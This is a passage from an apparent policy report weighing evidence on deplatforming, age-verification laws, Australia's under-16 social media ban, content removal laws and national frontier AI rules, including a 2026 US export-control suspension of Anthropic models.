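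Tweets about the three men fell by 92% on average, partly because users could no longer reply to them. Their most committed supporters also posted less, by a median of about 13%, and their toxicity scores fell by about 6%.

These averages hide large differences between supporters. Of Jones's 2,935 supporters, 1,234 posted significantly less after the ban, but 934 posted significantly more, with a median increase of 73%. The group that became more active included almost a third of the supporters of Jones and Yiannopoulos and a fifth of Benjamin's, though Jhaver and colleagues call it small. Few of its members became nastier, since only 87 of all Jones's supporters had significantly higher toxicity scores afterwards, while 172 had lower ones.

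The data cover only Twitter, so they can't show what supporters did on other sites. They were collected many months after the original bans and exclude supporters whom Twitter had banned by then. This biases the toxicity result towards improvement, because supporters who became extreme enough to be banned are missing.

*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) covers 165 bans of 101 influencers by YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. It tracks Google searches for each person and views of the person's Wikipedia page, measures that don't depend on any one platform. The comparison group is influencers whom platforms banned later.

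Interest jumped in the month of the ban and then fell steadily. After 12 months, Google searches were 63% lower than they would have been without the ban (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and Wikipedia views were 43% lower (24% to 57%). Horta Ribeiro and colleagues regard these figures as minimum effects, because the scandal that leads to a ban usually raises interest. That is reasonable on average, but a scandal can also end a career by driving away employers and sponsors, which could explain some of the decline.

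The figures are good evidence of lost reach but weak evidence about committed followers, who don't need to search for someone whose new channel they already watch. They also don't measure whether those followers became more extreme.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant difference between temporary and permanent bans, and recommend that platforms consider temporary ones. But the estimate is too imprecise to show that the two work equally well. For attention on Google, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 45% less to 135% more.

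### Parler

Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, had about 2.3 million daily users when Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol. It was offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram. All were Americans who let the Nielsen Company record their browsing.

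| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe sites together | No significant change | No significant change |

On phones, the gain elsewhere was about 90% of the loss at Parler. On computers, the gain exceeded the loss, though the margins of error overlap. This is the clearest case of near-complete displacement among the platform bans.

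The comparison group may be a weakness because of the spillover problem Butts describes. Its members used the sites that Parler's users moved to, so if the newcomers made those members more active on Gab, the study would understate how much activity moved. The period was also exceptional because the Capitol attack and the change of president gave people on the far right unusually strong reasons to be online.

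Horta Ribeiro and colleagues offer a conjecture to explain the difference between Parler and the influencers. Many people come across an influencer on YouTube or Twitter by chance, and a ban ends those encounters. Parler's users had chosen to be there, so they went looking for a replacement. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly by comparing chance viewers with deliberate ones after the same ban.

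Parler later returned with stricter moderation. According to *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023), existing users became less toxic and shared fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience articles, but they shared more links from other questionable sources. Visit counts would not capture the benefit of a site returning with stricter rules.

### Twitter after the Capitol attack

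Twitter banned Donald Trump on 8 January 2021 and removed about 70,000 accounts that spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) followed a panel of more than 500,000 active Twitter users. Misinformation on the platform fell, including among people who had followed the removed accounts. The number of panel members sharing material from QAnon, a conspiracy movement, fell from about 650 to about 200 in two weeks.

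The large panel makes the fall on Twitter convincing, although some of it may have happened anyway as the dispute over the 2020 election died down. The study doesn't cover other platforms.

Wei and Yang (2025), in *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, studied the desktop browsing records of 12,400 American Twitter users, almost none of whom Twitter had banned. In an analysis of 4,387 of them, page views on 28 alternative sites rose by about 6% immediately after Trump's ban, and the increase then faded. Twitter use didn't fall at first, and later fell only slightly. People who took up alternative sites mostly used them alongside Twitter instead of moving.

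The increase was concentrated among people who read strongly right-leaning news. Their daily use of alternative social networks rose by 8.9 percentage points, and by 12.3 points among those who had viewed at least ten pages of such news in the days before. They also visited alternative news sites such as The Epoch Times less often. Wei and Yang suggest this was because Twitter users were sharing fewer links to those sites, which would be a diffusion of benefits.

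These results cover seven weeks, and the trend before the ban is based on only five days of data. Parler also went offline three days after Trump's ban, so some of the growth at Gab and the video site BitChute may have come from Parler's users. Wei and Yang used YouTube, which banned Trump five days after Twitter did, to check whether other events that month could explain the results, and the check was mostly reassuring.

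*Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023) examined toxic language as well as traffic. Toxicity rose briefly on Reddit and Twitter and then returned to normal, while interest in Gab grew and Gab became more toxic. This is the pattern critics predict, but the study can't separate the effect of the bans from that of other events in January 2021. It also can't show whether Gab's existing members became more toxic or more toxic people joined.

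### From Twitter to Gettr

Gettr, a social network modelled on Twitter, opened in July 2021 and attracted many people whom Twitter had banned. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts, over Gettr's first ten months.

| Group | Active on an average day | Median toxicity score |
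|---|---|---|
| Banned from Twitter, on Gettr | 53% | 0.05 |
| Still on Twitter, on Gettr | 10% | 0.04 |
| Still on Twitter, on Twitter | 69% | 0.09 |

Banned users were five times as active on Gettr as users present on both sites. They also stayed longer. When the podcast host Joe Rogan joined in January 2022 and left ten days later, many other users left Gettr too, but the banned users left no faster than before.

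The comparison does not show that a ban makes people five times as active, because the banned users had one outlet and the others had two. Mekacher and colleagues did not measure how active the banned users had been on Twitter. If the banned users had been as active there as the people who kept their accounts, about 69% would have posted on an average day, so 53% would be a decrease.

The banned users were also not significantly more toxic than the others on Gettr. Users with accounts on both sites were more toxic on Twitter, mostly when they mentioned opponents such as Democratic politicians. On Gettr almost everyone agreed with them, so they had fewer people to insult. Moving to a friendlier site may therefore reduce abuse aimed at strangers, even if it doesn't moderate the views of the people who move.

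This contradicts an earlier study by Ali and colleagues, which found that people suspended from Twitter and Reddit became more toxic after moving to Gab. Ali and colleagues compared people's behaviour before and after the ban, while Mekacher and colleagues compared banned users with similar users who weren't banned. The studies also covered different sites, and Gettr's verified accounts belong largely to politicians and media figures, who have reputations to protect.

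### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum known for publishing people's private details and organising harassment. Some people have killed themselves after its members targeted them. In August 2022 a member sent police in Ontario a false report that led to an armed raid on a Canadian trans activist. She started a campaign for Cloudflare to stop protecting the forum from DDoS attacks. Cloudflare did so on 3 September, and other companies also dropped the forum, including some of the world's largest network operators.

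Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, analysed the forum's 10 million posts. The forum went silent for about a week in September and another in October, then recovered to roughly half its previous size.

The ban drove away a much larger share of casual members than of committed ones. Before the ban, 9% of users wrote about 80% of the posts. About half of this core stayed, compared with 13% of everyone else. The core members who stayed posted about three times a day, down from three and a half.

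The publicity also attracted people, and searches for the forum rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's decision. Vu and colleagues counted 1,488 newcomers. Their toxicity scores at least doubled for about two weeks, then fell to the level of existing members. Members used the forum's Telegram channels while it was offline but went back when it returned. Activity on its main rival, Lolcow Farm, did not rise significantly.

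By the end of 2022, about half the activity had moved to new hosts, and the posts were much the same as before. Setting m at 0.5 and k at 1 gives a net reduction of 50%. The campaigners failed by their own standard, because they wanted the forum gone. Vu and colleagues attribute this to the campaigners losing interest after a few weeks, while the operator kept finding new providers and eventually built his own protection system. They doubt that such efforts can work for long unless the authorities arrest or otherwise stop the people who run a site.

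### Weighing reach against intensity

In their study of the Reddit communities, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ask whether half as many posts that are each 10% more toxic would be an improvement. If harm is proportional to the number of posts and their toxicity, it falls by 45% (0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55). The question is hard only because different kinds of harm may respond differently to the number of posts and their toxicity.

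Suppose a forum does two kinds of harm. Its abusive posts upset or recruit people who come across them, and its core members organise harassment. Its platform bans the whole forum, and nobody gets around the ban on that platform. Most of the audience drifts away, but most of the organisers move to a private channel, where they become more aggressive.

| Invented case | Harm before | Share that moves (m) | Harm per unit moved (k) | Harm after |
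|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse that strangers see | 0.60 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.14 |
| Organised harassment | 0.40 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.62 |

Total harm falls by 38%, but harassment rises by 20%, which leaves victims of harassment worse off. The ban would increase total harm if harassment made up more than about 79% of the harm before the ban. Two people could agree on every number about users and posts and still disagree about the ban, because one cares mainly about what millions of people see and the other about what a few hundred might do.

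The real bans differ in how close they came to backfiring. Posting fell to about 45% of its earlier level after the move from r/The_Donald, so the average post would have had to become 2.2 times as harmful for total harm to stay the same. At Parler, almost all the activity moved, so even a slight increase in harm per post would have raised total harm. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured visits in the Parler case but not what people wrote, so it is unknown whether posts became more harmful after the ban most likely to have backfired.

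Timing also affects the balance. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a ban nearly stops a community from recruiting, so fewer members are left to move if the platform acts early. Waiting until a community is notorious gives it years of publicity first.

### Why offline harm is hard to measure

None of these studies can test the most serious objection to bans, which is that they push people towards violence. Vu and colleagues say they had no complaints or police reports they could use to measure harassment by Kiwi Farms members. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call the link between online signals and real-world harm "fuzzy".

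Serious attacks are so rare that even a halving or doubling can be impossible to distinguish from chance. Police record crimes by place and by suspect, but researchers usually know forum members only by username. Victims of harassment often can't tell which site their harassers came from. Platforms usually ban people across a whole country at once, often right after a violent event that also changes policing, so there is no good comparison group.

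Mekacher and colleagues describe changes in Gettr's Portuguese-language network before rioters stormed government buildings in Brasília in January 2023. But their data end in May 2022, eight months before the riot, and can't show that Gettr's users would have organised less if Twitter had kept them.

The nearest thing to a measurement of offline harm comes from Germany's NetzDG, a law that fines large social networks for failing to delete illegal hateful content. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that posts became less hateful and that people used the moderated platforms more. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, describe the effects as instant.

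This is encouraging but applies only partly to bans, because deleting a post leaves the user on the platform, among moderators and people who disagree. The estimate also compares more exposed places with less exposed ones, so it can't show the change in hate crime across Germany.

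## Age checks, social media bans and removal laws: how far does one jurisdiction's rule reach?

A platform enforces its own bans, but a government has to get websites to carry out its rules, including websites with no staff or money in its territory. The effect of a rule depends on how many websites comply and how users respond to the ones that do.

### Age checks on adult websites

Louisiana began requiring age checks on pornography sites in January 2023, and 24 other US states have followed. A site must confirm that each visitor is at least 18, for instance from a government-issued identity card, or risk fines. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors, adults included, in all of these states except Louisiana and Ohio. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating without checks.

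Brown and colleagues measured the result using browsing records that the research company Comscore collected, with the owners' permission, from about 550,000 computers and phones between 2022 and 2024. Because the states acted at different times, the researchers could compare devices in each of 15 states with devices in states where Pornhub was still open, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after it. Comscore assigns each device to its owner's home area, so a Texan who uses a VPN to appear to be in Canada still counts as a Texan. This allowed the researchers to estimate evasion, which most studies of online restrictions can't do.

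| Of every 100 hours spent on the 25 largest adult sites before the block | Hours |
|---|---|
| Already on sites that ignored the law | 50 |
| Continued on complying sites, through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from complying sites to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

The laws covered half the hours (c = 0.5), and the formula gives a 10% net reduction in harm if an hour does the same harm on every site. Harm would rise only if each hour that moved became more than twice as harmful.

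A smaller increase is plausible. Pornhub deleted everything that unverified users had uploaded after a 2020 newspaper column about child abuse videos on the site. Time spent on a site with looser rules could do more damage than the same time on Pornhub, but we can't tell how much more from browsing times.

The 30 hours of evasion are inferred, because Comscore doesn't record whether a device is using a VPN. Brown and colleagues attributed all remaining time on the complying sites to VPNs. Some of that time could instead come from people seeing Pornhub's block notice, or from devices that the researchers placed in the wrong state. The estimate barely changed when they dropped the areas that straddle state borders most heavily. Desktop computers make up 87% of the devices in the panel, whereas Pornhub says that 92% of its American visits come from phones. The panel also misses all private browsing.

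Some of the 10 hours that disappeared from adult sites may have moved to places the study doesn't count as adult sites. Time on Reddit and TikTok, which both carry some sexual material, seemed to rise after the blocks. The estimates are imprecise, and the combined increase is less than half of the time that adult sites lost.

Total time on all adult sites was down 3% in the first month and 8% in the second, with no sign of the effect fading. But the study covers only those two months, and the piracy research suggests that is too soon to judge whether the effect lasts.

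### What adults' browsing says about children

The panel includes only adults, but the laws were meant for children. When an adult gives up a legal website because it has blocked the whole state, that is a drawback of the law, so the 10% isn't an estimate of the benefit legislators wanted.

Brown and colleagues found mixed indirect evidence on minors. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave similarly. But desktop viewing fell more in households with children than in those without, which might mean that children using the family computer gave up more readily.

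The laws probably cover less of what teenagers watch than of what adults watch. Most apply only to sites where at least a third of the material is pornographic, which leaves out social media. In a 2023 American survey cited by Brown and colleagues, 44% of teenagers who seek out pornography watched it weekly on dedicated sites and 38% on social media. For these teenagers, c could be well below 0.5.

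Search data show a similar fall for the complying site but are less informative about what its users did. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* reports a 51% fall in searches for the main complying site, close to the 54% fall in time on Pornhub in the Comscore panel. Searches for VPN services rose by 23.6%. That is good evidence that people looked for a way round the block, but it doesn't show whether they installed a VPN or how long they used it. Google also locates searchers by IP address, so if someone connects through another state, their searches aren't counted in their own.

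### Closing one leak at a time

Pornhub's owner, Aylo, wants governments to move age checks from websites to devices. A phone would record its owner's age at setup and report it to any adult site, even if the owner used a VPN. Brown and colleagues point out that this could reduce evasion but would do nothing about sites that ignore the law.

The formula gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. If device checks ended evasion, and current VPN users split evenly between stopping and moving, as the others did, half of the covered hours would move and the net reduction would rise from 10% to 25%.

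Now suppose that VPNs still worked but every site obeyed. The people who now move to sites that ignore the rule would have to either use a VPN or stop. If three evaded for every one who stopped, the same ratio as for everyone else, the net reduction would again be 25%. Either reform on its own leaves three-quarters of the activity in place, because some of the people it blocks switch to the other way of avoiding the rule.

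### Australia's under-16 ban

Australia tried to regulate a whole market at once. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million. The law does not penalise children or parents, and it does not cover messaging services or online games.

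*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and early April. Of the 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18, whom the law doesn't cover. If the younger group would otherwise have matched the older one, the ban was keeping off about 27% of the 14- and 15-year-olds who would have used the platforms.

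That figure depends on the comparison group. Use rises with age among older Australian teenagers, so 14-year-olds would probably have used the platforms a little less than 17-year-olds anyway, and 27% may be too high. Comparing with American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5% of whom used the same platforms, gives an estimate of 35%. Teenagers don't seem to have lied much about their own use. When they were also asked with a technique that hides each person's answer, the estimate of use was 64.5%.

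The low figure reflects weak enforcement as much as teenagers evading the ban. Of the banned group, 64% said no platform had removed their account. Three-quarters thought the restrictions were easy to get round, most often by lying about their age when a platform asked (57%). VPNs, the main way round the American blocks, came lower, at 30%.

By April, about a quarter of the banned teenagers were staying off the platforms. Two months later, about 5% were, according to the revised version of the paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*.

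### The tipping point

Bursztyn and colleagues had expected a decline. Teenagers get more out of a social network when their friends are on it, so staying off is easier when others stay off too. In a second survey of 328 teenagers, they asked what share of their peers would have to stop before they would stop too. Banned teenagers said 68% on average, and believed that about 30% had stopped.

Suppose 27 pupils in a school year of 100 are staying off social media, and each pupil will stay off only if enough others do. If only 18 of the 100 would stay off when 27 do, nine go back online. The remaining 18 are too few for some of them, who go back as well. The number keeps falling until everyone still off has enough company.

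In the second survey, the stable level was about 15%. To check this, the researchers asked the teenagers who were staying off what they would do if only a third of their peers stayed off, and 42% said they would return. With a larger sample, Bursztyn and colleagues estimated the stable level in the low single digits.

Popularity also encourages teenagers to stay on the platforms. Of the teenagers surveyed, 44% thought those who obeyed the ban were less popular than those who didn't, and 5% thought they were more popular. Among banned teenagers, those still on the platforms reported about twice as many Instagram followers as those who had left.

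At almost every level of adherence, fewer teenagers said they would stay off social media than were needed to maintain that level. These answers suggest that a government couldn't rely on the ban to sustain itself once two-thirds of teenagers had stopped. The number would drift down unless platforms kept shutting teenagers out or attitudes changed.

The fall to 5% fits this theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that teenagers gradually learned the workarounds from one another. The thresholds are also guesses about a hypothetical situation. The strongest link to behaviour is that teenagers who thought most of their close friends were still on the platforms were more likely to be there themselves (81% against 37%). That could equally mean people choose friends with similar habits.

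Age limits split school classes, which may lead more underage students to use banned platforms. Fourteen-year-olds said that about one in ten of their classmates was 16 or older, and 15-year-olds said nearly four in ten. Use of banned platforms was 57% among 14-year-olds and 68% among 15-year-olds. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a ban by school year would leave no classmates who can use the platforms openly.

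They also suggest limits on daily use instead of a complete ban. Bursztyn founded a company that makes tools for limiting screen use, and Duckworth advises it and owns shares in it, so readers may want to treat that recommendation with more caution than the survey results.

### The official figures

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, is the main official survey. It questioned the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the ban or around its start, and again in March and April 2026.

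| Children aged 10–15 | Around the start | About three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Pinterest (not restricted) | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used BeReal (not restricted) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Used Reddit (restricted) | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
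| Had a parent who didn't know they had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

In a later survey of Australian children, account ownership fell by a fifth but use fell by only about 5%. The law restricts accounts, not viewing, so children can still watch YouTube without an account, and they can also borrow a parent's phone. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) reported a more favourable early figure from the regulator, a drop in account ownership from 49.7% to 31.3%. The later survey deserves more weight because it followed the same children, but it has no comparison group, and children tend to use more social media as they get older.

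Other surveys give different levels of use because their questions differ. A survey for the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, found 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds still active on the platforms. A British study reported in the South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) put the share still using social media at 85%.

Counts of deleted accounts make the ban look much more successful, but they don't show how many children are offline. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. In The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), Meta counts 1,536,000 on Facebook and Instagram over the first year. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so these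 totals must include many spare, dormant or repeat accounts. For example, a child who loses three accounts and opens a fourth adds three to the count but is still online.

Displacement was small compared with continued use of the restricted platforms. Pinterest use rose by about five percentage points. Children also used messaging services and online games more often, but Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no significant change in their use of AI chatbots. Most children noticed little change in their wellbeing, and 65% said the ban had not affected them.

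The ten-point rise in parents who didn't know about their child's use is more worrying. It appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. If children now hide what they do online, adults are less likely to notice bullying or a stranger's messages, and an hour on Instagram becomes more dangerous. Use fell so little in the survey that it would have to become only about 5% more harmful to cancel the fall, if harm is proportional to the number of children using the platforms.

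One row of the table shows that fewer children now think everyone their age is on social media, which seems to conflict with the claim by Bursztyn and colleagues that the social environment had barely changed. Both findings could be right, because the two studies cover different ages. Fifteen-year-olds already have friends and followers to lose, while many ten-year-olds have never opened an account. Parents of the younger group also reported less pressure to allow what other parents allow. If these children reach 14 without having joined, their thresholds may be lower, though older teenagers on the platforms will still attract them.

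So far the ban has mostly tested partial enforcement. About half of the children who kept accounts said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, and another 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly. An account that nobody checks is outside c in the formula, even if the law names the company that runs it. The regulator is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the government plans to double the maximum fine, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Reddit has challenged the law in Australia's highest court.

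### Laws that make companies remove material

Removal laws ask something different of a company. It must delete particular material, and its users can stay.

Germany's NetzDG applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. They had to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and systematic failures could bring fines of up to €50 million. Smaller networks were exempt from the main duties, so an angry user could move to one but would lose most of their readers.

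Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz found that people used the moderated platforms more after Germany's law, perhaps because large audiences kept them on platforms where the law was working. Large audiences also keep Australian teenagers on platforms that Australia's law is meant to keep them off.

NetzDG was harder to enforce against Telegram, which operates from Dubai. German officials had trouble even delivering letters to the company before they fined it about €5 million in 2022.

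Child sexual abuse imagery is illegal almost everywhere, so a country's share of it depends largely on how quickly its hosting companies remove it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and asks hosts to take them down, says Britain hosted 18% of the known material in 1996 and has hosted less than 1% since 2003. British hosts therefore became of little use to distributors, but people in Britain could still reach copies on foreign servers, so many British internet providers also block addresses on the foundation's list.

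The Netherlands, which has a large hosting industry, shows how a national share can mislead. It hosted about three-quarters of the pages the foundation confirmed in 2020 and two-fifths in 2021, after the Dutch government had begun publicly naming hosting companies that were slow to act. But the number of confirmed pages worldwide rose from about 153,000 to 252,000, so the Dutch total fell only from about 118,000 to 103,000, while the total elsewhere rose from about 35,000 to 149,000.

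Some of that increase could be Dutch material that moved, and some reflects how the foundation searches. A single site with thousands of pages can also change a country's position. The figures provide evidence of a modest fall in Dutch hosting, but almost none about whether fewer people saw the images.

### Backpage

In April 2018 the FBI seized Backpage, the main American site for sex advertisements, which prosecutors accused of profiting from trafficking. Days later the president signed FOSTA, which made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution.

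A 2021 review by the US Government Accountability Office found that the trade had spread across many platforms and that some operators had moved their sites abroad. Prosecutors had used the new offence only once. Law enforcement officials said it had become harder to find victims and gather evidence, partly because Backpage used to answer legal requests for its records and foreign sites often didn't.

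Critics of unilateral restrictions warn about this loss of influence. If an advertisement moves to a site where police can no longer trace the person who posted it, it becomes more harmful even if its content is unchanged. No reliable count of trafficking exists for the years before and after, so the net effect is unknown. A fall in the number of advertisements would not settle the question, because most people who sell sex are not trafficking victims, and those who lost a way to screen clients may have been worse off.

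### Why some suppliers obey

Whether a company was foreign or domestic doesn't explain whether the adult sites followed the state laws. Pornhub's owner is Canadian and the company behind XVideos and XNXX is Czech, so all three sites were foreign to the states that passed the laws.

Brown and colleagues conjecture that Pornhub had more to lose than its two rivals. It was the best-known site in the industry and had already been through a scandal over child abuse videos. In Texas it blocked visitors less than three weeks after the state's attorney general sued its owner. The two rivals relied on being less famous and harder to sue.

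That advantage may not last. As users leave the company that obeys, its rivals grow and become more attractive targets for lawsuits. Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law, removing one of the industry's main legal arguments. The figure of 50 hours that the laws did not reach comes from the years before these changes, and the share could shrink if the lawsuits succeed.

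Governments can also regulate the companies that connect a site to its users. American age-check laws generally exempt internet providers, search engines and cloud hosts, so a site that defies the laws stays online. British piracy orders required internet providers to block sites, which extended coverage to sites that would never cooperate. Users can still get round blocking with VPNs, and careless blocking harms lawful sites. Device-based age checks would give Apple and Google a similar role, but adult sites would still have to act on the age signal.

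Australia had the opposite difficulty. Its law reached all ten platforms, which belong to large companies that can't easily ignore a wealthy country. But the law requires reasonable steps, and outsiders can't easily see how thoroughly a company looks for 15-year-olds. An official can check in a minute whether Pornhub opens in Texas, but the Australian regulator had to survey children to learn that platforms had not asked many of them their age.

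## Frontier AI rules set by one country or state

Frontier AI developers have more to lose by defying a government than adult websites do, because they have staff, servers and business customers in the countries that regulate them, and regulators know who they are. But a developer can obey a law in ways that move harm instead of reducing it, such as relocating to a country with looser rules or keeping a product out of the country with strict rules. Users can also turn to foreign models that the law doesn't reach.

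### What the laws require

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the strictest duties reach | Providers, wherever based, of general-purpose models on the EU market that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies as SB 53 |
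| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
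| Duties begin | August 2025, with fines a year later | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU also requires makers of less powerful general-purpose models to document them and to publish a summary of their training data. A Code of Practice that the EU finalised in July 2025 explains how developers can comply.

None of these laws requires a government's approval before release. The two state laws regulate disclosure more than conduct, because each company writes its own framework. This makes them easy to obey, so companies have less reason to avoid them, but it also limits how much harm the laws can prevent directly.

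Developers can avoid some duties by using a model only inside the company, without moving or withholding anything from customers. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that internal systems often include the most capable versions, but systems never meant for sale fall largely outside any formal regime. California is a partial exception because it requires large developers to send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

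### Would developers leave?

The evidence for relocation is mostly threats and forecasts. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a Californian bill, SB 1047, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed it, so the warning was never tested. Since he signed SB 53, a less strict bill, in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all kept their headquarters in California.

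The EU law applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, so moving would achieve little. A developer that moved from Paris to Dubai and still sold its model in France would have the same obligations, and could avoid them only by giving up European customers. New York's law likewise covers models that companies develop or deploy in the state.

Frontier AI developers also have few places to move to avoid one jurisdiction's rules. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and that the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year. A developer can register a company anywhere but can't easily move its data centres and researchers.

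These obstacles are better at keeping companies from leaving over modest rules than over severe ones. A law that stopped a company from training its next model would give it a much stronger reason to leave, but no jurisdiction has tested that. Some relocation might also be less visible than a change of headquarters, because a founder who starts a company in Singapore instead of San Francisco never appears in a list of departures.

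### Products kept out of Europe

Developers have withheld products. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features there, and released them on European iPhones the following spring.

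Both companies were mainly objecting to other laws. Meta's dispute was over using Europeans' data for training, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which makes large platforms open up to competitors. These cases show that companies can treat Europe differently when a rule affects a particular feature, but not that requirements for safety testing or incident reports would cause the same reaction. Meta's licence also let Europeans use products that other companies had built on the withheld models, so the restriction was only partial.

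### The order of 12 June 2026

The closest thing to an experiment came from the US government, which had promised light regulation. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to make either version available to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States.

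Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable* (2026) says the directive covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

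The suspension is unusually easy to study because it was imposed from outside, took effect within hours, ended on a known date and left every other model available. Evasion was close to impossible because the models ran only on servers that obeyed the order, and a VPN could not help when the service was off everywhere. But customers had had Fable 5 for only three days, and nobody has published a count of attacks or other harm during the suspension. Researchers can use the episode to study where use went, but that alone would not establish a net reduction in harm.

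### Where Fable 5's users went

Most Fable 5 users seem to have moved to another Anthropic model. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can record which model helped with a piece of work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used these records to follow 297 developers who had tried Fable 5, alongside 8,908 who used Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still on sale. It measured work in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code.

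| Period | Share of the 297 developers' pull requests that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 available, 9–12 June | 82.3% |
| Suspended | 0.9% |
| Available again, 2–15 July | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of their pull requests named Opus 4.8. The developers also kept up their pace, averaging 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 while it was suspended and 5.2 after it returned, including those opened without Claude's help.

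The quality of the work apparently changed little. The share of pull requests accepted within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). This is a crude measure, since more than nine in ten were accepted anyway and the developers approved nearly all of them themselves. Hua's data also come only from public projects and from the small minority of pull requests that name a model. They can't show how many people moved some of their work to OpenAI or a Chinese developer.

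For ordinary programming, then, the substitute was almost as good as the original. Hua suggests that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do. The order was aimed at people who might need the newest model for tasks the older one couldn't do, so the behaviour of ordinary programmers is a poor guide to how much attackers lost.

Only about a quarter of the work went back to Fable 5 when it returned. Anthropic had limited its use and was about to charge extra for it, so the low figure isn't clear evidence that customers had lost trust or come to prefer an alternative.

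### Did users turn to Chinese models?

OpenRouter is a marketplace that sells access to models from many developers through one interface. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a buyer there can switch models by changing one line of text. Because switching is so easy, if the order drove customers to foreign models, the shift should be visible on OpenRouter.

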